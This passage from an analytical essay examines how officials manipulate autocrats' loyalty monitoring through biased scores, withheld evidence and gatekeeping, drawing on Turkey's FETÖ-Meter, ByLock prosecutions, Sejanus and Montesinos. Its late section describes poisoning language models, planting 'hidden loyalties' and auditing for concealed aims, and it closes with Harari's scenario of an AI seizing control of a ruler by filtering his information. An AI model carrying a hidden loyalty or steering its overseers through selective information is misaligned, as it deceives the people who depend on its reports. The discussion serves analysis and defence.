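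Testing every recording doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a laboratory is right nine times out of ten about both genuine and forged recordings, and a faction has slipped 10 forgeries into a collection of 1,000. The laboratory will catch 9 of them, but it will also reject 99 of the 990 genuine recordings. More than nine in ten of its rejections will be mistakes. An operator who wants to save a friend can cite any of these mistakes as scientific evidence that a genuine recording is forged.

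He can improve his chances further by choosing the laboratory that examines the evidence. In the Sledgehammer investigation, three experts from Turkey's state research council, TÜBİTAK, produced a report that seemed to authenticate the CDs, and the judges repeatedly refused to appoint anyone else to look for tampering. The defendants filed a complaint against the three experts in 2015, but the experts had already left the country, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

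## Turning records into a loyalty score

An operator who can decide how to interpret genuine records has little need to forge any. In Turkey, an officer's high grades at military school, short engagement before marriage and service at NATO each added points to a score that could end his career, though none of them was wrongdoing.

### Building a score

Someone who builds a loyalty score usually starts with past cases, meaning people he believes were disloyal. He looks for indicators, facts that were more common among those people than among their colleagues, and gives each one a weight, the number of points it is worth. A person's score is the sum of the weights that apply to him:

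score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each w is a weight, and each x is 1 if the indicator applies and 0 if it doesn't. The system flags anyone whose score reaches a threshold, unless an official has entered an exception for that person. Officials choose the weights in a points system, whereas a machine-learning system calculates them from the past cases.

The past cases can carry an old bias into a new system. Suppose a fifth of a country's officials have worked in the south, and they are no more disloyal than the rest. The last security chief disliked them, and 60 of the 100 officials he purged had worked there. A program trained on those 100 cases will rate officials who have worked in the south as six times as likely to be traitors. Deleting the column for region won't fix this, because the program can pick up the same pattern from schools and former bosses. The new operator may continue his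 predecessor's purge without knowing it.

Choosing the indicators gives him more opportunity to skew the score, because factions differ in their habits. If his rivals trained abroad and his friends trained at home, he can count foreign degrees, foreign contacts and foreign bank accounts. He can justify each indicator, since spies do recruit abroad. But one posting to Brussels may trigger all three, so their small weights can add up to a large penalty.

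The operator can also look at everyone's scores before he sets the threshold. If his rivals' scores cluster around 6 and his friends' around 5, he can set it at 5.5 to flag mostly his rivals, and it would be hard to prove that 5.5 is the wrong number. Making exceptions is a cruder method, but every such system needs some because undercover officers have suspicious contacts as part of their job. The operator can add his friends to the list of people who are exempt.

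### Why most flags are wrong

Even if no faction has manipulated the score, it can flag more loyal officials than disloyal ones when disloyalty is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 senior officials are disloyal, a base rate of 1%. A system correctly flags 90% of the disloyal officials, or 9 people, but also flags 5% of the 990 loyal ones, or about 50 false positives. The ruler gets a list of about 59 names, with only 9 of them disloyal.

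Whoever sells this system to the ruler can truthfully say that it is right about 95% of the officials, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row of this table shows the system just described, and the other two rows use made-up but plausible numbers.

| Threshold | Disloyal officials flagged (of 10) | Loyal officials flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are right |
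|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | about 10 | about 34% |
| Middle | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| Low | 10 | about 198 | about 5% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in systems that watch whole populations. If a program that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will catch nearly all ten and also flag about 10,000 harmless people. The ruler must choose between a low threshold, which angers innocent people, and a high one, which misses enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to alternate between the two, tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it after a backlash, as China did when it dropped most of its covid restrictions in December 2022.

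They also argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which goes too far. A better system could lower the false-positive rate, even though the base rate is fixed. If it wrongly flagged one loyal official in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the ruler's list would have about 10 names, and 9 would be right. But the records may not contain enough information to make such a system possible. For example, two generals who discuss a coup on a walk, with their phones at home, leave almost nothing for a program to find.

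The dilemma is also different for an elite than for a population. A ruler's staff can read 59 files carefully, which they couldn't do with 10,000. But each mistake is more dangerous, because a wrongly accused general may have troops and may decide, as Silvanus did, that rebellion is safer than waiting.

A factional operator can exploit this dilemma because he can justify moving the threshold in either direction. After a scare, the ruler will want a lower threshold, and an operator whose rivals are just below the old one will gladly lower it. Some officials ignore thresholds and change people's ratings directly. During China's covid controls, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code couldn't travel. In 2022, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling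 to a protest about their savings.

### A bias that overall accuracy can't reveal

Now suppose the operator biases the system against a rival network of 200 officials. Disloyalty is equally common inside and outside the network, and the system still catches 90% of disloyal officials in both groups. But it wrongly flags 20% of loyal officials in the network and only 2% of loyal officials elsewhere.

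| | Rival network | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 200 | 800 |
| Disloyal officials | 2 | 8 |
| Disloyal officials flagged | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Loyal officials flagged | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| All flags | about 41 | about 23 |
| Share of the group flagged | 21% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 31% |

The rivals now look about seven times as disloyal as everyone else, although they are no more likely to be disloyal. The totals barely change, with the list growing from about 59 names to about 64 and the share of officials the system judges correctly falling from 95% to 94.4%.

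A careful operator can remove even that small difference by flagging 17% of loyal rivals instead of 20%. The biased system then makes as many false accusations as the fair one and has the same overall accuracy, but the rivals still look about six times as disloyal. So a ruler who tests the system only as a whole can't detect the bias.

The ruler can detect this by comparing groups. The difference between 21% and 3% should make him suspicious, but it isn't proof, because the rivals might really be less loyal. The last row of the table is better evidence. If investigators follow up every flag, nearly a third of the flags outside the rival network turn out to be right, compared with only one in 23 inside it. That gap suggests the system flags rivals on much weaker grounds.

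This test has two weaknesses. The ruler has to know who belongs to which network, and factions don't disclose their members. The follow-up also has to be honest. If the operator's friends run the interrogations, flagged rivals may confess even if they are loyal, and the system will then look most accurate about the people it is most biased against.

### Turkey's FETÖ-Meter

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers attempted a coup, occupying the Bosphorus bridges and bombing parliament. About 250 people died before the government regained control. Officials said 8,651 soldiers took part, about 1.5% of the armed forces. The government blamed the Gülen movement, which it calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation (FETÖ), and wanted to find its hidden followers. By April 2021 the defence ministry had dismissed 21,650 people from the armed forces, about two and a half times the number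 who took part in the coup attempt.

Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who headed the navy's personnel department, designed an Excel spreadsheet called the FETÖ-Meter to help with the search. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a report for the London civil-liberties group Statewatch, gives the fullest account. A special unit in Yaycı's department began operating in September 2016, though Yaycı said he had started designing such a system seven or eight years before the coup. The unit collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions, including 19 million lines of banking data and the phone and internet records of about a million numbers. Yaycı said the unit needed only a written request to get the data.

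The unit profiled at least 810,000 serving officers, retired officers and relatives. Yaycı said there were 97 criteria and about 290 sub-criteria. Other accounts give 58, 70 or 78 main criteria, perhaps because the list kept growing. Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, published a version of the list in 2018, which Yaycı confirmed was authentic. These are some of its weights.

| Criterion | Points |
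|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock, an encrypted messaging app | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organisation that the government later closed | 3.0 |
| Conduct during the coup, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| A relative dismissed by emergency decree | 0.05 to 2.5 |
| Fluctuating grades in foreign-language exams | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| A post at NATO or as a military attaché | 0.1 to 0.3 |
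| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Marriage after a very short engagement, or none | 0.05 |
| A denunciation through official channels | 0.01 |

Someone with less than 1 point was to be monitored. A score from 1 to 2 meant a thorough investigation, from 2 to 3 suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more certain dismissal. There was no category for people above suspicion. Şener wrote that scoring zero was almost impossible, and that even someone who did had been investigated as a suspect.

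An officer could lose his job just for having a successful career. For example, he could score up to 0.2 points for high grades at military school, 0.3 for an early promotion, 0.6 for high evaluations, 0.4 for serving as a senior commander's aide, 0.7 for taking the staff officers' course and 0.3 for a NATO post. These maximum scores add up to 2.5, enough for suspension or dismissal, while the minimum scores for the same career add up to 0.75, which would only get him monitored. The sub-criteria presumably determined where in each range an officer fell, so whoever wrote and applied them had great power over him.

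None of the criteria that Turkut and Yıldız list lowers a score. The more the unit knew about an officer, the worse he looked, so an operator could raise a rival's score just by collecting more data on him. Mistakes could also spread through families. If the navy wrongly dismissed one brother, the other's score could rise by as much as 2.5 points, which might be enough to get him dismissed as well.

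### The case for the meter

Some of the strange criteria respond to a serious problem the government had in identifying Gülen's followers. The pro-government Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018) points out that Gülen told his followers to disguise themselves and that nearly all the officers accused of joining the coup denied taking part. Investigators therefore looked for traces that were harder to hide. For example, officers with exactly the same number of right answers in a military exam might have received the answers in advance, which is also why good grades could look suspicious.

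The newspaper credits the meter with identifying 4,500 suspects in the navy and 600 civilian handlers, and reports that some of the officers it detected cooperated and exposed others. Yaycı described it as a "decision support program", which suggests that people made the final decisions. Some of the suspects very likely did belong to the movement.

But a count of suspects doesn't show how many were guilty, and the confessions are weak evidence of guilt. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed a former officer who said that senior officers at the General Staff beat suspects and gave them electric shocks to extract confessions and names. Another remembered Yaycı spending almost half of a briefing at the Gölcük naval base urging the audience to confess and promising a safe way out to those who did. The same man said that at an earlier briefing in Mersin, Yaycı had said an officer who claimed to have met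 his wife on a bus was certainly lying, because the movement arranged its members' marriages.

Publishing the criteria also made them less useful. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Any real member still undetected in 2018 could learn from Şener's book what to avoid. An innocent officer who read it still couldn't undo an engagement or a degree that counted against him.

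### How an app became proof of disloyalty

Using ByLock was enough by itself to get someone dismissed, and a criminal court could treat it as proof of terrorism. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported that in September 2017 the justice minister cited a ruling by the top appeals court that ByLock was adequate evidence. The courts reasoned that the movement had designed the app for its members alone.

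Three months later, prosecutors announced that they would review the cases of 11,480 people whose phones had connected to ByLock without their knowledge. By then the authorities had identified 215,000 alleged users and opened investigations against more than 23,000, according to Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017). So at least one in 19 people on the list was probably there by mistake. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Ankara's chief prosecutor would ask for the release of nearly 1,000 people if there was no other evidence against them.

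Daily Sabah's *FETÖ installed ByLock on 11,480 smartphones without user permission* (2017) reports the prosecutor's explanation that the movement had used software called Purple Brain to direct unsuspecting people's phones to ByLock, supposedly to hide the real users among innocent ones. The software's alleged author, a former employee of the state research council TÜBİTAK, had apparently fled four days after the coup attempt. If this is true, the people under surveillance corrupted the evidence against them and put strangers in prison by doing so. The explanation also suited prosecutors who had accused thousands of people by mistake.

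The cases had other problems besides redirected traffic. One of the officers in the Statewatch report said the connection records against him showed 96 hours of continuous use, which a court expert called impossible. Another said the navy reported him to prosecutors without waiting for the intelligence service, which eventually replied that it had found no trace of the app on his phone. Police also arrested Taner Kılıç, the chair of Amnesty International's Turkish branch. Amnesty International's *The Taner Kılıç Prosecution* (2017) reports that two independent forensic examinations of his phone found no sign that anyone had ever downloaded ByLock to it.

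The European Court of Human Rights' *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) summarises its judgment in the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher from Kayseri whom a Turkish court had sentenced to more than six years in prison, mainly for using the ByLock app. The European court held by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law. Turkish law required proof that a member knew the organisation's aims and intended to further them, but the Turkish courts had convicted people for using ByLock regardless of what they wrote or to whom, which created an "almost automatic presumption of guilt".

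By 16 votes to 1, the judges also found that the trial had been unfair. The Turkish courts had withheld the raw data from Yalçınkaya and had not responded to his request for an independent examination. They had not answered his point that the intelligence service's lists of users contradicted one another. They had not explained how they knew that only members had used the app, which anyone could download for about two years. The judgment puts the number of identified users at around 100,000, less than half the figure from 2017.

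ByLock use could still have been a useful indicator of membership, despite the ruling. Members may well have used it far more than other people did, which would have given an investigator good reason to look further. The mistake was to treat that one indicator as proof. A loyalty score makes the same mistake whenever a single indicator's weight is larger than the threshold for flagging someone.

Turkey's justice minister said the judgment showed that the court could not rule impartially, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*. In December 2025, the court found violations in the cases of more than 2,400 other people convicted over ByLock, according to MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ‘ByLock’ cases*. In September 2026, Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* reported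 three more rulings covering 947 people.

### Did the meter serve a faction?

The best evidence that it did is that Yaycı chose the unit's staff partly from officers whom prosecutors had put on trial in Sledgehammer and in Ergenekon, a case about an alleged nationalist underground. Both sides agree on this. Turkut and Yıldız treat it as grounds for suspicion, while Daily Sabah mentions it with approval, since the movement's "sham trials" had put these men in prison. The officers knew a lot about the movement and had strong reason to want revenge on it.

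One interviewee worked in the unit for three months, entering names into the personnel database. He said the meter was based on lists that defendants in the two trials had compiled, naming thousands of officers, some of them dead. Another interviewee reported hearing from an Ergenekon convict that the defendants had listed everyone in the army except themselves as potential suspects. If these accounts are right, the past cases used to build the score came from one faction's blacklist.

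The criteria also counted heavily against officers with Western connections. The navy told one interviewee that the evidence against him included a master's degree from Purdue University in Indiana, a score of 97.5 out of 100 in English and a posting as an attaché. The motive may have been factional, or a sincere belief that the movement had captured the best foreign postings.

The most direct claims about exceptions come from Adem Yavuz Arslan, an exiled journalist whom Cevheri Güven cites in an article for the news site Turkish Minute. Arslan says that the meter flagged Colonel Fahri Can Yıldırım, but somebody took him off the list of suspects. He also says that ultranationalist officers who favoured closer ties with Russia and China didn't suffer the usual consequences when it flagged them. But the sergeant who built the software for Yaycı lost his job after it flagged him. Arslan calculated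 that Yaycı himself would score 5.8 points, far above the line for dismissal. The article doesn't break down that figure, so readers can't check it, but the published weights make it plausible that a successful admiral would do badly.

A larger exception was that the meter scored soldiers and their families but not the country's politicians. A deputy chair of the AKP, the movement's former ally, resigned after saying on television that the party had worked with the Gülen network "to liquidate the putschists", according to Duvar English's *AKP official in charge of media resigns*. Many politicians might have scored badly on schools, donations and bank accounts.

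The Statewatch report has serious limits as evidence. It relies mainly on interviews with ten former naval officers, whom Turkut and Yıldız found through personal contacts and recommendations. All ten had lost their posts and now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers. All deny any link to the movement, but outsiders can't verify their denials, and one thinks the coup was probably "controlled". The report also states that every military dismissal after the coup was based on the meter. But Güven, a critic of the system, connects it with 2,620 of the navy's 3,934 expulsions, or about two thirds.

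The evidence for the scorecard doesn't depend on the interviews, because a supporter of the government published it and its designer confirmed it. Some interviewees also had documents. One man's document listed accounts that he and his brothers supposedly held in 2017 at Bank Asya, which was linked to the movement and had closed in July 2016. The same kind of dating error exposed the Sledgehammer forgers, though this one may have been due to carelessness.

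It is fairly clear that one faction's bitter enemies ran the meter, and the meter's criteria probably hurt some kinds of loyal officer more than others. It is much less certain that anyone altered scores to protect friends. Settling that would require the scores, exceptions and later findings for each group of officers, which nobody has published.

The meter outlasted the career of its designer, Yaycı. According to Al-Monitor, the army was due to adopt it in March 2019. Yaycı had been with Erdoğan on the night of the coup, and Erdoğan had praised his work on a maritime border agreement with Libya. But in May 2020 Erdoğan moved him from his post as the navy's chief of staff to the General Staff. Yaycı learned of the move at three in the morning and resigned two days later. Duvar English's *Rear admiral who resigned after Erdoğan's demotion says he was set up* quotes his complaint of "lies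 and slander via a plot", which he compared to the Gülenists' methods. Şener said the allegations that Yaycı had rigged tenders were false. RealClearWorld's *What Can a Retired Sailor Teach Us About Turkey?* (2020) notes that others saw a simpler reason for the move, that Erdoğan had limited patience with officers who became politically influential.

### What a program can learn from frightened people

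Yaycı's team chose its weights by hand. A program that learned them from data would avoid some of a designer's prejudices, but the data would have to come from people who hide what they think.

Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, which affects the AI systems trained on it. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang tested how repression affects a censor's own software. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he used a real model from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The more repression there was, the less accurately AI could pick out what to censor, especially during political crises. People who fear punishment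 write fewer of the posts that a program would need as examples.

Adding more data of the same kind didn't easily fix the problem. Material from countries without censorship helped more, because people there openly write what a Chinese user would only hint at. Law (2026) adds in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the filters, so even a good set of examples goes out of date.

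Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with senior officials, but the problem is probably worse for them. They have more to lose than a Weibo user and long practice in choosing their words. There are also few confirmed plotters to train a model on, and some of them may have been mislabelled in an earlier purge. Data from free countries would be little help, since it doesn't include generals openly discussing whether to overthrow this ruler.

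A program trained on officials' speeches and messages may learn to separate careful people from careless ones, rather than loyal from disloyal. A loyal minister who grumbles about a bad policy would score worse than a plotter who praises it. Bank transfers and travel records are less misleading, because people send money and travel for reasons other than appearing loyal, at least until they learn which transfers and trips affect their scores.

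An operator can exploit the shortage of good examples. If the data contain only a few dozen "known traitors", adding five of his rivals could noticeably change what the program looks for.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

Anyone who opened Yaycı's spreadsheet could see that a NATO post counted against an officer. A language model that rates a person from their whole file has no such list of scoring weights. Its ratings depend on billions of internal numbers, and nobody can find a rule about NATO just by looking at them.

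Small changes to such a model's training data can change its political answers. In a 2026 study of state media and chatbots, Eddie Yang, Margaret Roberts and their colleagues added a small number of documents to a model's training data and found that it gave systematically different answers to the same political question (UC San Diego, *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*). The researchers say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments had done this on purpose, but they expect governments to try.

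In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment in which about 250 documents planted in training data could give a language model a hidden tendency to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Larger models needed no more documents than smaller ones. Making a model lenient towards one general's protégés would be a subtler change, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take.

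Researchers use the term "hidden loyalty" for a model that secretly favours a person or group while seeming to work for everyone. An operator could train one on examples in which his friends' files always receive low scores. He can often get the same result with a line in the model's instructions or a short program that adjusts its scores afterwards, but an inspector can read instructions and programs more easily than a trained model.

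Audits can sometimes find a model's hidden aim. In an exercise that Anthropic described in March 2025, its researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model from outside, and it failed. The aim had nothing to do with politics, and the teams knew there was something to find.

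An inspector working for a ruler would have a harder task. He could give the model two copies of the same file with different patrons' names and compare the scores, which would expose a simple preference. But he would have to guess which names to try, and he could still miss a preference that depended on some other detail, such as a phrase the operator's friends put in their reports. To do more than test the model's outputs, he would need its training data and internal workings, and the operator controls access to both.

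## Deciding what reaches the ruler

A general with a clean file and a low loyalty score can still lose his post if the ruler sees neither. The ruler relies on the reports he is given and the people who are allowed to see him. An official who controls both can undo the work of everyone involved in the monitoring, even if he had no part in it himself.

### Sejanus and the emperor's letters

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, under Tiberius (ruled 14 to 37 CE). In *The Annals*, Tacitus blames him for the emperor's turn to tyranny. According to Tacitus, Sejanus urged Tiberius to leave Rome for somewhere pleasant. Sejanus would then decide who saw the emperor and control most of the letters, because soldiers carried them. Tiberius left in 26 CE, settled on the island of Capri the next year, and never entered Rome again.

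Tacitus isn't sure that Sejanus caused Tiberius to leave Rome. Most earlier historians thought so, but Tacitus points out that Tiberius stayed away for years after Sejanus died, and so probably had his own reasons. Cassius Dio, a senator who wrote about two centuries after Sejanus, describes the result. Sejanus had befriended the emperor's companions so thoroughly that they told him everything Tiberius said or did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing.

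The best-known victim of this arrangement was Titius Sabinus, a Roman knight who still openly visited the widow and children of Germanicus, the emperor Tiberius's dead nephew and adopted son. Sejanus wanted to get rid of that family. Four former magistrates wanted to become consuls, and they believed that only Sejanus could arrange it. One of them, Latinius Latiaris, made friends with Sabinus, praised his loyalty to the family and let him complain. Sabinus was soon insulting Sejanus, and then Tiberius. The four needed witnesses, so the other three hid above the ceiling to listen while Latiaris got Sabinus talking again in the room below. They wrote to Tiberius, who denounced Sabinus in a New Year's letter to the Senate in AD 28, and Sabinus was executed at once.

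Sabinus had said what the report attributed to him, and according to Tacitus, the four even described their trick to the emperor. But nobody on Capri seems to have had a reason to speak up for Sabinus. Tacitus records that Latiaris was the first of the four to be punished, but only after Sejanus had fallen from power.

Until her death in 29, the emperor's mother, Livia, could bypass Sejanus. Tacitus writes that there was still a refuge while she lived, because Tiberius was used to obeying her and Sejanus didn't dare set himself above her. Soon after she died, the Senate received a letter from Tiberius attacking Germanicus's widow and eldest son. People in Rome believed Livia had been holding it back, which would mean that she was filtering letters too.

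Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, credits the fall of Sejanus in October AD 31 to Antonia, the emperor Tiberius's sister-in-law. She found out that Sejanus was plotting, wrote a full account, and gave it to Pallas, her most trusted servant, to carry to Capri. Tiberius read it and had Sejanus killed.

The evidence for this story is thin, though it would be a perfect example of a letter that bypassed the gatekeeper. Josephus is the only ancient author who gives Antonia the main role. He wrote some sixty years later, and this part of his book is largely about Agrippa, a Jewish prince and friend of Antonia. Dio mentions a secret letter from Antonia only in an anecdote about the secretary who took it down, and leaves it out of his account of the fall. Tacitus's account of the fall is lost.

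In Dio's version, Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a long letter for the Senate. Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him new powers. Sejanus sat through the reading until the letter ended with an order to arrest him. By then he had evidently lost control of the emperor's letters, or had never controlled them as fully as people thought.

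Tacitus and Dio were senators writing about Sejanus, a disgraced traitor, and Tiberius, an emperor their class hated. Velleius Paterculus had served under Tiberius and published around 30, while Sejanus was still in favour. He praises Sejanus as hard-working and modest, and obviously had his own reasons for doing so. Sejanus plausibly controlled access to Tiberius, since he commanded the soldiers at the door, but no surviving account names a letter that he stopped.

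### Zhao Gao's deer

Zhao Gao served the Second Emperor of Qin, who came to the Chinese throne as a young man in 210 BCE. Sima Qian's *Records of the Grand Historian*, written about a century later, reports that Zhao Gao persuaded the emperor to preserve his dignity by staying out of sight in the inner palace. Government business then went through Zhao Gao.

Li Si, the chancellor, wanted to warn the emperor about the rebellions spreading through the country. Zhao Gao offered to tell him when the emperor was free, but sent for him whenever the emperor was enjoying himself with his women. After the third interruption the emperor was furious, and ready to hear that Li Si was a plotter. Li Si wrote an appeal from prison, which Zhao Gao threw away, saying that prisoners couldn't petition the throne. Zhao Gao also sent his own men to the cell, posing as the emperor's inspectors, and had Li Si beaten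 each time he withdrew his confession. When the emperor sent a real inspector to check, Li Si took him for another impostor and repeated the false confession.

In 207 BCE Zhao Gao, now chancellor, presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the people around him. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao then found legal pretexts to punish those who had said it was a deer. He now knew which courtiers would contradict him in front of the ruler, and the others had seen that they could be punished for doing so.

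Sima Qian tells the story again in his life of Li Si, but in that version everyone says the deer is a horse. The emperor decides that he must be losing his mind and sends for a diviner. The two versions can't both be accurate, and perhaps neither is, since Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced Qin and had no reason to make Qin's last court look sane. But they describe different dangers. In the first, the operator tests the courtiers, while in the second he gets the ruler to distrust his own eyes.

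An operator could easily repeat the first today by putting an obvious mistake into a report that goes to twenty officials and seeing which of them correct it.

### The man between Fujimori and his generals

A better-documented gatekeeper is Vladimiro Montesinos, a former captain whom the Peruvian army had expelled in the 1970s. In 1990 he helped Alberto Fujimori, then a presidential candidate, out of a tax scandal and became his adviser. Fujimori won the election, closed Congress with the army's help in April 1992, and governed until 2000.

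By the end of 1990, senior officers could reach President Fujimori only through Montesinos, according to *El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, part of the Peruvian Supreme Court's judgment in Fujimori's later trial. Montesinos never formally headed the national intelligence service (SIN), but he ran its meetings after the general who held the title opened them. In November 1991, a decree put the SIN above the intelligence branches of the army and police and made it a crime for any public or private body to refuse it information. It also ended the SIN's duty to report to the prime minister, according to Human Rights Watch, so only the president received its reports. Congress repealed the decree within weeks, but Fujimori brought most of it back after closing Congress. The judges concluded that Montesinos had built a single "intelligence channel" to the president.

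Montesinos also played on Fujimori's fears, if the stories are true. Shortly before Fujimori took office, Montesinos warned him that assassins were about to strike and moved him, hidden in the boot of a car, from a crowded hotel to an army club where few people could visit. He claimed that the navy was bugging Fujimori's house, so they had to meet late at night in a room that only three people could enter. On election night he told Fujimori that the cook at the celebration dinner would poison him. Fujimori ate nothing, and Montesinos laughed about it the next day. *Montesinos y las Fuerzas Armadas* (Rospigliosi, 2000) takes these stories largely from Francisco Loayza, who had introduced the two men and was the third person with access to the room. The details are uncertain. The main text names a guerrilla group as the supposed assassins, but a footnote gives Loayza's version, in which they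 were a government death squad.

Montesinos used the same method against generals. Rospigliosi's 1996 magazine column *El Cuento del Golpe* accuses him of fabricating a charge against Juan Fernández Dávila in November 1990 and leaking it to the press. The general was due to command the army in 1991 but had to retire. Within about a year the command had gone to Nicolás Hermoza, an ally of Montesinos.

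The column also describes a large omission, which deceived the elite instead of the ruler. On the morning of 5 April 1992, Montesinos and Hermoza showed the army's regional commanders videos, photographs and diagrams to convince them that the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, was about to take power. They didn't give the commanders the guerrilla leader's own count of his fighters and weapons, which the police had captured in January 1991. Because of that count, the SIN had known for more than a year that the movement was not close to taking power. It had fewer than 2,000 people in Lima, including helpers, against at least 100,000 soldiers and police. Its army had about 150 rifles nationwide, excluding one valley for which there was no count. But the bombings in Lima were real, and the commanders were inclined to believe the worst.

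It is less clear who controlled whom. In October 1990, American army analysts were already describing Fujimori as "in the hip pocket" of the SIN (National Security Archive, 2000). The Peruvian judges regarded Montesinos as a subordinate who acted on Fujimori's behalf and reported to him. Rafael Merino Bartet, an adviser at the SIN, gave an account that could reconcile these views. He said Montesinos obeyed the president in the early years, then shared decisions with him, and in the last year made many without asking.

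Fujimori kept his adviser Montesinos on even after receiving a true report of the case against him. Máximo San Román, Fujimori's first vice-president, testified that he had personally given Fujimori an army intelligence report on Montesinos's past.

Montesinos asked the people he bribed for written receipts and had the meetings filmed, as McMillan and Zoido describe. In September 2000 somebody leaked a video of him bribing a congressman. Montesinos fled the country, and in November Fujimori announced his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo.

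### Why leaving things out works

An operator who filters the ruler's information risks the ruler noticing a gap. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, independently worked out when silence reveals that a person is hiding something.

Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5, and each can prove his quality but can't lie about it. The seller of a 5 proves it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 4 at best, and will pay only for the average quality of the silent sellers' goods. The seller of a 4 can get more than that by proving his quality, so he does too. The same reasoning then applies to the 3 and the 2. In the end only the seller of a 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer his quality from his silence.

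This only works if buyers know that the seller has proof to show. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers company managers who sometimes have no news. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has nothing to report or is withholding bad news, so a manager can hide bad news by staying silent. An operator benefits from the same uncertainty, because the ruler can't tell whether a missing document never existed or the operator left it out.

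Suppose 20 of a ruler's 100 officials are disloyal. For half of the 80 loyal ones, there is a document that clears them, such as a hotel record showing that a general was nowhere near the plotters' meeting. An honest operator shows the ruler all 40 documents. Of the 60 officials without one, 20 are disloyal. So when a ruler who trusts the operator sees no such document for an official, he raises his estimate of the chance that the official is disloyal from 20% to 33%.

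If the operator hides every clearing document, all 100 officials look the same to the ruler, and a missing document is no longer evidence of disloyalty. Based on what the ruler can see, the chance that any one official is disloyal is still 20%. But a ruler who trusts the operator will put it at 33%, even for the 40 officials whom a document would have cleared completely.

Better monitoring makes this worse as long as the ruler trusts it. The more complete the ruler believes the records are, the more suspicious a man looks when they contain nothing in his favour.

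| Loyal officials for whom a clearing document exists | What a trusting ruler concludes from silence | True figure if the operator hides every document |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 71% | 20% |

Usually an operator would hide only his rivals' documents. Suppose the 100 officials are split into two equal factions, each with 10 disloyal members, and 90% of the loyal members have a document that clears them. The operator gives the ruler the 36 documents that clear his friends and withholds the 36 that clear his rivals. If the ruler dismisses everyone without a document, he loses 14 of the operator's friends, 10 of them disloyal, and all 50 rivals, 40 of them loyal. A ruler who compared the factions would notice that one had 36 documents and the other had none. But no comparison would reveal an operator who hid only three documents because he was after three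 particular generals.

In Grossman's and Milgrom's theory, the person with good news brings it forward himself. A general with an alibi would do the same if he could reach the ruler, so an operator who omits evidence must also control access to the ruler. Zhao Gao had to throw away Li Si's appeal as well as keep his own account one-sided. Digital records help the operator in one respect, because the general can't ask for the record that would clear him if it sits in a database he has never heard of.

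People are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with poor results often withheld them, and the other players overestimated the hidden results. If rulers are like these volunteers, hiding a rival's alibi does somewhat less damage than the table suggests, and hiding a friend's offence works better than the theory predicts, because the ruler takes the absence of a report to mean that nothing is wrong.

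### Could an algorithm take Sejanus's place?

In his book *Nexus* (2024) and an essay for Wired, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI threatens dictators as well as helping them. Subordinates have always been the main danger to autocrats, and some have controlled a ruler by controlling what he knew. An AI that handles all of a ruler's information could gain the same control. Harari imagines a surveillance system that wakes the Great Leader in the night with a warning that his defence minister is about to kill him and a request for permission to strike first. The leader will die if he refuses and the warning is true, but if he gets used to approving such requests, the system is in charge.

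Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* argues that an AI could gain control much more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy. An AI that had learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". According to the article, the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

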